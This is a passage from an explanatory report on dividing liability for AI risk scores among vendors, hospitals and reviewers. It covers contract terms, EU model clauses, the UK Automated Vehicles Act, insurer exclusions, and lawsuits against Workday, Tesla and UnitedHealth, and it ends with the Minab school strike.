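Vendors usually promise notice only of changes that make a product worse. The hospital needs notice of any change that could alter the scores, including improvements. It could ask for thirty days' warning, a trial in which the new version runs beside the old one without showing staff its scores, and the right to keep the old version for a limited time. The trial would reveal an update that nearly doubled the number of alerts before nurses had to deal with them. Vendors will reasonably resist supporting old versions for long. Urgent security fixes need an exception.

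#### Logs and error rates

PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* warns that developers often control the evidence needed to explain a recommendation. The hospital should have its own copy of each score, with the time, the software version, the threshold, everyone who received the alert and the reviewer's decision. The vendor also needs information from the hospital, because it can hardly halve the false alerts without learning which ones were false, and only the hospital knows that. Lawyers for buyers usually recommend banning the vendor from using customer data to improve its models, but a hospital that wants better alerts may prefer to allow it solely to reduce false alerts, within privacy law.

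#### Incidents and other recipients

Each party should report serious errors to the other within a fixed time, including errors that a reviewer caught. The vendor should tell the hospital about faults it finds at other customers, since one hospital may see a rare failure only once. If anyone outside the hospital receives alerts, the agreement should name them and require the software to withdraw a cancelled alert from every screen. At Kenwood, ten people in the police department received the gun alert, so the school district would also have needed an agreement with the police about what a cancellation meant.

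#### A review duty the buyer can meet

The hospital should promise only as much review as its staff can do. If the contract requires a nurse to check every alert, a vendor's update that produces more alerts could put the hospital in breach. A better clause would cap alerts, perhaps at 650 for every 10,000 patients. Above the cap, the vendor would have to reduce the number and could not blame the hospital for reviews its nurses had no time to do.

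#### Indemnities tied to fault

Each party can promise to cover the other's losses from claims to the extent that its own failure caused them. The vendor's failures would include a false test result or an update without notice. The hospital's would include ignoring an alert or using the software on patients the vendor had ruled out.

Vendors will ask for an exception, and its wording matters. Morgan Lewis suggests excluding the vendor's liability where a claim results from the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review. This is fair if the review would have prevented the harm. But suppose an update cuts sensitivity from 80% to 50%, and one of the 30 extra missed patients dies. No alert went out for that patient, so nurses had nothing to review. If the clause excludes liability whenever the hospital has missed *any* review, the vendor could avoid liability by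 pointing to an unrelated alert that a nurse skipped that week. Adding the words "to the extent that the missing review caused the loss" prevents this.

#### Higher caps for injury

As in the North Port example, a liability cap equal to a year's fees would cover little of an injured patient's claim. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* describes the usual compromise of keeping the general cap and adding a higher "super-cap" for certain serious losses. Its examples come from finance and mostly concern misuse of data, but a hospital can ask for the same structure for physical injury.

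Vendors argue that open-ended liability would far exceed their fees, and this argument is strongest when the same fault can reach every customer at once. Suppose a vendor charges 200 hospitals $150,000 a year each, or $30 million in total. If a bad update led to a $2 million claim at one hospital in five, the claims would total $80 million, and the vendor might go bankrupt before paying most of them. A super-cap of $3 million per hospital would not reduce that total, because every claim is below it. The super-cap therefore protects a hospital only as far as the vendor's insurance can pay, and the hospital should ask whether claims from the vendor's other customers count against the same policy limit.

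Pinsent Masons adds that suppliers who build on another company's model may pass that company's disclaimers on to their customers. A hospital should ask to see those terms, and can then insist that the supplier accept the risk or lower its price.

### Duties from design to shutdown

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported in September 2026, wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to divide responsibilities clearly. HTN, a health technology news site, quotes the commission's concern that frontline staff may be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". According to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the government has accepted all 44 recommendations and will publish an implementation plan by spring 2027. Until then, hospitals and vendors have to work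 out the division themselves. For the invented hospital, the division could look like this.

| Stage | Vendor | Hospital | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Test the software, and disclose which patients it was tested on and where it fails | Define the decision that the score will inform | Test report |
| Local test | Supply the software for a silent run | Supply records and confirm which patients deteriorated | Sensitivity and specificity on local patients |
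| Launch | Provide an adjustable threshold and training material | Set the threshold, staff the review and train the nurses | Expected number of alerts, staff rota |
| Daily use | Keep the software running and watch for unusual numbers of alerts | Review alerts and look after patients without one | Decisions and outcomes |
| Update | Give notice and run the new version silently | Compare the two versions, then accept or refuse | Both sets of results |
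| Incident | Preserve the logs and warn other customers | Protect patients, preserve records and tell the vendor | Timeline of the event |
| Shutdown | Give notice and hand over the logs | Return every ward to manual checks | Confirmation from each ward |

Some of these duties are also legal requirements, so the contract can settle only who does the work and who pays for it. Others are shared in practice, whatever the table shows. A vendor that sees the number of alerts double overnight should call the hospital, even if monitoring the wards is the hospital's job.

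### The EU's model clauses

Public bodies in Europe can base such an agreement on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses turn many of the AI Act's requirements into contract terms, so a buyer can enforce them before the high-risk rules apply. They are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document rather than its official position.

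The supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. An annex leaves space for the required levels of accuracy. The supplier must keep any logs it controls for as long as the agreement lasts and hand them over at the end, and an optional clause gives the buyer real-time access. If the supplier substantially modifies the system, the supplier must assess it again. The buyer can carry out an audit once a year, or after such a modification, and can publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the supplier's reasonable audit costs unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations.

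These terms are much better for a buyer than most vendors' standard ones, but they leave gaps. The indemnities cover claims about intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, and the clauses include nothing on physical injury or liability caps. The supplier need not give advance notice of changes that fall short of a substantial modification, so it might make a small adjustment that doubles the alerts without warning the buyer. The clauses also put nearly all the duties on the supplier. They require a system that people can oversee, but do not require the public body to provide enough people to oversee it.

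In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2023 version of the clauses for carrying the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts. The criticism still seems fair, because the current version copies the Act's weak duty to keep reviewers "aware" of automation bias almost word for word. Even so, the clauses may spread beyond the public sector, since IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports that private companies increasingly use them as a reference.

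### Moving responsibility by statute

A legislature can also shift responsibility directly, without relying on the parties to negotiate. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) does this for self-driving cars by creating the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control of an authorised vehicle while it drives itself. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives.

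The user-in-charge's protection normally ends a set period after the vehicle signals them to take over. It does not apply if they tampered with the vehicle to make it drive itself where it should not. They also remain responsible for matters such as being fit and qualified to drive.

Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains that every authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which takes over responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Under an earlier law from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait while the companies dispute fault.

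The Act avoids the position that Rafaela Vasquez was in when the Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg. A vehicle qualifies only if it can drive safely without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Otherwise, the person in the seat is the driver. Vasquez would not have benefited, because Uber's test car almost certainly would not have qualified. Advertising must also match this division, so under regulations described in the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), only authorised or officially listed vehicles may be marketed with terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". A company therefore cannot sell a car as autonomous while its terms make the customer responsible for driving.

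A hospital contract could borrow the takeover period, so that a nurse becomes answerable for an alert only after she has had the agreed five minutes to assess it. The contract should also avoid one weakness of the Act, which requires the user-in-charge to prove that they held that role at the time and that the takeover period had not ended. The evidence is likely to be in the vehicle's data, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to that data as one of the most significant unsettled questions for insurers.

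Most of the Act's main provisions should take effect in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they will work. The transfer of responsibility is fair to manufacturers and the public because the state first checks each type of vehicle. Copying the provisions for risk scores would be difficult because no public body checks every gun detector or welfare score.

### Insurers' exclusions

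Some insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risks. Many existing liability policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Insurance Journal (2026) reports growing interest in three optional exclusions from ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. The exclusions remove cover for injury and other harm "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. One applies to product liability, which matters to vendors.

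Whether these exclusions apply to a risk score depends on how they define generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Software that produces only a number probably falls outside this definition, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. That argument is much stronger if a language model writes an explanation next to the score.

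The insurer Berkley has a far broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors. It applies to any use or development of AI, and to claims about the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. A claim that a hospital's board had set up a useless review could therefore be excluded.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt some version quickly, though some may charge more for the risk instead. A hospital should therefore read its own policies before renewal. It should also ask for written confirmation that the vendor's insurance covers injuries caused by its AI, because a $3 million indemnity from a small company whose insurance excludes AI may be worth almost nothing.

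### Buyers with little bargaining power

Few buyers can obtain everything on this list. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that customers who spend heavily can often negotiate better terms, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to. Local testing is also harder for a small hospital. In a test on 1,000 patients, only about ten would deteriorate. If the software caught eight of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from under 50% to nearly 100%.

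Small hospitals could test and negotiate as a group, which would give them more cases and a larger contract to offer. The Epic results suggest that each hospital should still check its own number of alerts, which takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity. A buyer that can win only one or two changes should probably ask for notice of updates and copies of the logs before a higher cap. Both cost the vendor little, and without them the hospital might be unable to show that the vendor had caused a loss.

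If the vendor refuses even those, the hospital can limit what an alert triggers, as Clifford Chance advises for AI agents. If each alert led only to an extra set of readings costing $50, the 495 false alerts would cost $24,750, compared with $396,000 for the needless emergency calls. The response to the 80 correct alerts would be slower, and the hospital would have to decide whether the delay was safe for its patients.

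## Dividing responsibility after harm

An agreement between a vendor and a deploying organisation does not bind a person harmed by a wrong score, so harm can lead to two disputes. In the first, the injured person claims compensation from whoever the law makes liable. In the second, the vendor and the deploying organisation argue about who should bear the cost. The indemnities and liability caps in their agreement apply mainly to this second dispute. Courts have decided very few claims about AI scores. The most informative American cases concern job applicants, a car crash and nursing care, and none is finished.

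### Whether the injured person can sue the vendor

Workday sells recruitment software that scores, sorts and ranks job applicants for other companies. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring, 2025) reports that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the federal laws he relied on did not apply to it because it was a software vendor, not an employer.

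A federal court in California dismissed Mobley's first complaint, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let an amended version proceed. She accepted that Workday could be its customers' *agent* (a party that acts on their behalf) because the employers had plausibly handed over the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Epstein Becker Green quotes her as writing that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The law firm Akin notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much authority Workday's AI had. A vendor whose software only stored applications would probably have had a much better defence.

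*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* reports that Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. This theory suits claims about software because an applicant does not have to prove that a program or its developer intended to discriminate.

On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which applicants aged 40 and over can opt into. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that differences in how customers used Workday's tools did not prevent the court from grouping the claims at this early stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the judge described Workday's use of its recommendation system as a "unified policy". A vendor with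 a thousand customers may therefore face one very large claim instead of each employer facing a small one. The consultancy Integral Recruiting reports that in December 2025 the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list so that affected applicants could be notified.

In 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had already taken that view, but their rulings do not bind courts in California, and Lin's court rejected the argument in March. According to Mondaq, in June the court again let significant parts of the case continue and refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on an age discrimination question. A later appeal could still remove the age claim. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated or that Workday was an agent.

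Human review by Workday's customers could affect Workday's liability. If recruiters read every application and often departed from the score, Workday could argue that nobody had delegated a decision to it. That argument would fail if the software rejected people before anyone looked. Similarly, the duties of SCHUFA, the German credit agency, depended on how strongly lenders relied on its scores. Discrimination law applies directly to employers, so an applicant who learns from a notice which company used the tool could also sue that company.

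Other kinds of harm lead to different legal claims. The students at Kenwood accuse Omnilert of negligence, and a person who is physically injured can often argue that a product was defective.

### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

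Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had already settled with them and was not a defendant, but the jury still had to decide his share of the fault. In August 2025 it found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation that Tesla must pay as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums are Tesla's 33%, so the full compensation comes to

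($19.5 million + $23.1 million) / 0.33 ≈ $129 million.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Full compensation | about $129 million |
| McGee's 67%, which Tesla does not owe | about $86 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | about $243 million |

Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so McGee's share of the responsibility did not reduce them. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, which is more than it would owe without the punitive damages.

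The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a feature to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla on appeal stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

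Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. A product fails the *consumer expectations* test if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the *risk-utility* test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unsafe. Under both tests, a user's carelessness does not automatically relieve the manufacturer of liability, because carelessness can be foreseeable.

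The business groups reply that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect these features, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it. They also warn that manufacturers will stop adding safety features if each one exposes them to a claim that they should have added more. The point about braking is reasonable and resembles the hospital's choice of threshold, where catching more real dangers brings more false alarms. The same objection is much weaker against the road restriction, which would only have switched off Autopilot where Tesla had not designed it to work.

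Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that cut, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total, including about $128 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

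The verdict differs from the outcome of the Uber crash in Arizona, where prosecutors charged only the safety driver. But the verdict came about partly because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault, or the driver's family, would have collected nothing.

A patient is in the bystanders' position, because they had no part in reviewing the alert. The nurse's mistake can shift some liability from the vendor to the hospital, but it does not reduce the patient's compensation. A hospital that sued the vendor in negligence for its own losses would be in the driver's position. If a court found the hospital 67% at fault for a $2 million loss, the hospital would recover nothing in most states and $660,000 in a state that only reduces the award.

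### Whether clinicians or software decided in the UnitedHealth case

The American insurer UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with similar past patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

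His estate and other members sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of doctors. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law overrode most of their claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. The court can therefore examine whether people made the decisions, as promised, without examining whether each patient needed the care. The promise of human judgement gave the injured side its main ground for suing, although vendors write review clauses to protect themselves.

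UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's process. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors. The company says that only these doctors refuse care, after looking at each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan patients' return home and to help set dates for reviewing whether patients still qualify.

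Even if this account is accurate, the tool may have influenced the refusals. A patient cannot lose cover until somebody reviews the case, and the tool's forecast affects when that happens. Someone with a forecast of 17 days may face a decisive review much earlier than someone with a forecast of 40 days. The doctor might judge both cases fairly and still review the first at a time when refusal is more likely.

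The plaintiffs say the influence was much more direct, and that staff who departed from the tool risked losing their jobs. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, which is less than five hours for a 20-day forecast. If the target applied to the average over many patients, staff would have had more freedom in individual cases, but still a reason to offset each long stay with a short one.

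The lawsuit's best-known claim, which UnitedHealth denies, is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the newsletter only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The court has also cited a Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, the increase alone does not show how much the tool contributed.

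In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left the question of who made the decisions for a later stage. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class.

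The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) uses an unusual measure of loss, arguing that members overpaid for insurance because they did not receive the review they had bought. On this theory, a patient could have a claim even if a careful doctor would also have refused coverage. UnitedHealth's new defence is the *filed-rate doctrine*, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

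### How disclaimers and review clauses fare in court

Law firms expect review clauses to be a main point of dispute in AI litigation. Baker Donelson's *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier* explains that plaintiffs will argue that the clauses are inconsistent with the vendor's marketing, while vendors will cite them to argue that relying on the output was unreasonable. Few courts have ruled on this for risk scores, so the Tesla case is the best guide available.

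#### When marketing promised more

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that it had provided extensive warnings and that the judge should not have let the jury hear Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot. Judge Bloom rejected these arguments. The plaintiffs had also criticised the name "Autopilot" for overstating what the car could do. The jury evidently did not think the warnings settled the matter, although the verdict does not show how much weight it gave to the marketing.

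A buyer that signed a disclaimer is in a weaker position than an injured bystander. If the hospital accepted software "as is", it would usually need to show that the vendor had misled it, and its contract may exclude earlier sales claims. The patient signed no such contract and can use those claims to show how the vendor expected people to use the software. An advertisement saying the software "frees nurses from routine checks" would make it harder for the vendor to rely on terms that require a nurse to check every alert.

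#### When the vendor knew that users relied too much

A vendor that knows its customers have stopped checking its scores will struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case cited earlier Autopilot crashes, and Marquette University Law School links this history to the punitive damages. Tesla objected that the earlier crashes were too different to be relevant, which could matter on appeal.

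For the vendor of a risk score, the equivalent evidence would be logs showing that nurses accept alerts within two seconds, or complaints from several hospitals about alarm overload. The vendor could respond by warning its customers, changing the screen or reducing false alerts. It could also decide not to collect the logs, so that nobody could prove what it knew. A claimant can sometimes argue that the vendor should have known anyway, but this is harder to prove. A buyer can reduce this temptation by requiring the vendor to monitor and report review times.

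#### When the buyer skipped the review

A skipped review helps the vendor only if a proper review would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose a nurse in the invented hospital accepts a false alert without reviewing it, and the treatment injures the patient. The hospital's tests found that nurses who review alerts properly still accept 40% of false ones. A proper review would therefore have had about a 60% chance of stopping this one, which is enough in a civil court, where a party usually has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. If careful nurses accepted 60% of false alerts, the chance would be 40%, and the vendor would probably fail to show that the skipped review made a difference.

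A court would prefer evidence about the particular patient to an average. If the patient's sensor had visibly come loose, almost any nurse who looked would have noticed. Either side could still use the hospital's tests of its review as evidence, so the hospital should expect its lawyers to ask about them. This is not a good reason to avoid testing, because the hospital would also have to explain why it never checked whether its review worked.

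### Who finally pays

Suppose the injured patient in the hypothetical hospital wins $2 million. The court finds the hospital 70% at fault for the skipped review and the vendor 30% at fault for an update that increased false alerts. The vendor charges the hospital $150,000 a year. How much each finally pays depends on their contract.

| Terms between vendor and hospital | Hospital finally pays | Vendor finally pays |
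|---|---|---|
| No term affects the claim | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
| The hospital indemnifies the vendor for all claims about its use of the software | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| The vendor's liability to the hospital is capped at one year's fees | $1,850,000 | $150,000 |
| Each indemnifies the other for its own fault, with a $3 million super-cap | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |

The third row assumes that state law lets the patient collect the whole $2 million from the hospital, which then claims the vendor's $600,000 share but recovers only $150,000. If the patient could collect only $1.4 million from the hospital and had to claim the rest from the vendor, the cap would not matter, because it does not bind the patient.

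Loring calls the result a "liability squeeze", in which courts are making it easier to sue vendors while contracts move the cost back to buyers. The hospital in the second row pays for a fault that the court attributed to the vendor. The hospital may have a defence, because many American courts enforce a promise to cover another party's negligence only if the wording is very clear. A vendor may also find it hard to pass on punitive damages, since some states do not allow companies to insure against them.

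How the hospital and vendor handle the patient's case can also change the result. Indemnities usually require prompt notice of a claim and often let the paying party control the defence. A hospital that settled quickly without telling the vendor might lose an indemnity it was otherwise entitled to. If the two blame each other in court, each will produce evidence that helps the patient. Many contracts require little cooperation, so Mondaq recommends checking whether the vendor has agreed to cooperate in lawsuits and regulators' inquiries.

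### The records each side needs

An injured person normally has little more than a medical file or a rejection letter, while the companies hold the records needed to explain the decision.

| What someone must prove | Useful records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | The score, threshold, software version and input data | The vendor, and the buyer if it kept copies |
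| What the reviewer saw and did | The screen, the time spent, the decision and any notes | The buyer |
| Whether the reviewer could disagree | Staff rotas, speed targets, appraisals and training records | The buyer |
| What the vendor knew | Test results, complaints and other customers' override rates | The vendor |
| What the vendor promised | Advertisements, sales presentations, manuals and the contract | Both |

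The hospital mainly needs the vendor's records to show that an update caused the false alerts. The vendor needs the hospital's decision log to show that a nurse skipped the review, and the nurse needs the rota and the targets to show that she had no time for it. The patient needs all of this evidence.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) indicates what a court considers relevant. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. She also ordered documents from the company's AI Review Board, and performance and pay records for the staff who recommend care, going back to November 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare the periods before and after UnitedHealth began using the tool. She did not require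 the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool, which she thought irrelevant to the promise in the plan documents. Plaintiffs can therefore gather much of the evidence that a review was nominal without examining the model.

Large document requests take time. Hilton (2026) reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that UnitedHealth needed another month because the records covered almost a decade.

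Records may also be deleted before a lawsuit begins. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is far too short for most lawsuits. The collective action against Workday, for example, covers applicants since September 2020, and the court approved the plan for notifying them only in December 2025. The hospital should keep its logs at least until the patient's deadline to sue has passed, and should suspend routine deletion as soon as a claim seems likely. It also needs the vendor to preserve the old version of the software, since an updated model may give the same patient a different score.

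A missing record can hurt the company that should have kept it. Suggestions at the Tesla trial that the company had deleted crash data were among the likely reasons for the punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla argued that the judge should not have admitted the evidence about data.

### The strike on a school in Minab

American forces used Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon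 had not published its findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

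These statements fit very different accounts of what happened. The software could have worked correctly on old information, or ranked the school as a target when better information was available. A human decision could mean an hour spent checking recent images or a few seconds spent approving a list. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long each check took, because many teams work at once and may have prepared targets in advance. To establish which account is correct, investigators would have to publish what Maven displayed about the building, how old that information was, who approved the strike, how long they had, and what happened to the warnings.

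The families may never obtain those records through a lawsuit, because American law generally bars claims over combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected a suit against both the government and the makers of a warship's air defence system after the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The same reasoning would probably protect Palantir and Anthropic as well as the Pentagon. Without a court order, the Pentagon decides how much of the record becomes public, and if Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic does not know enough to supply the rest.
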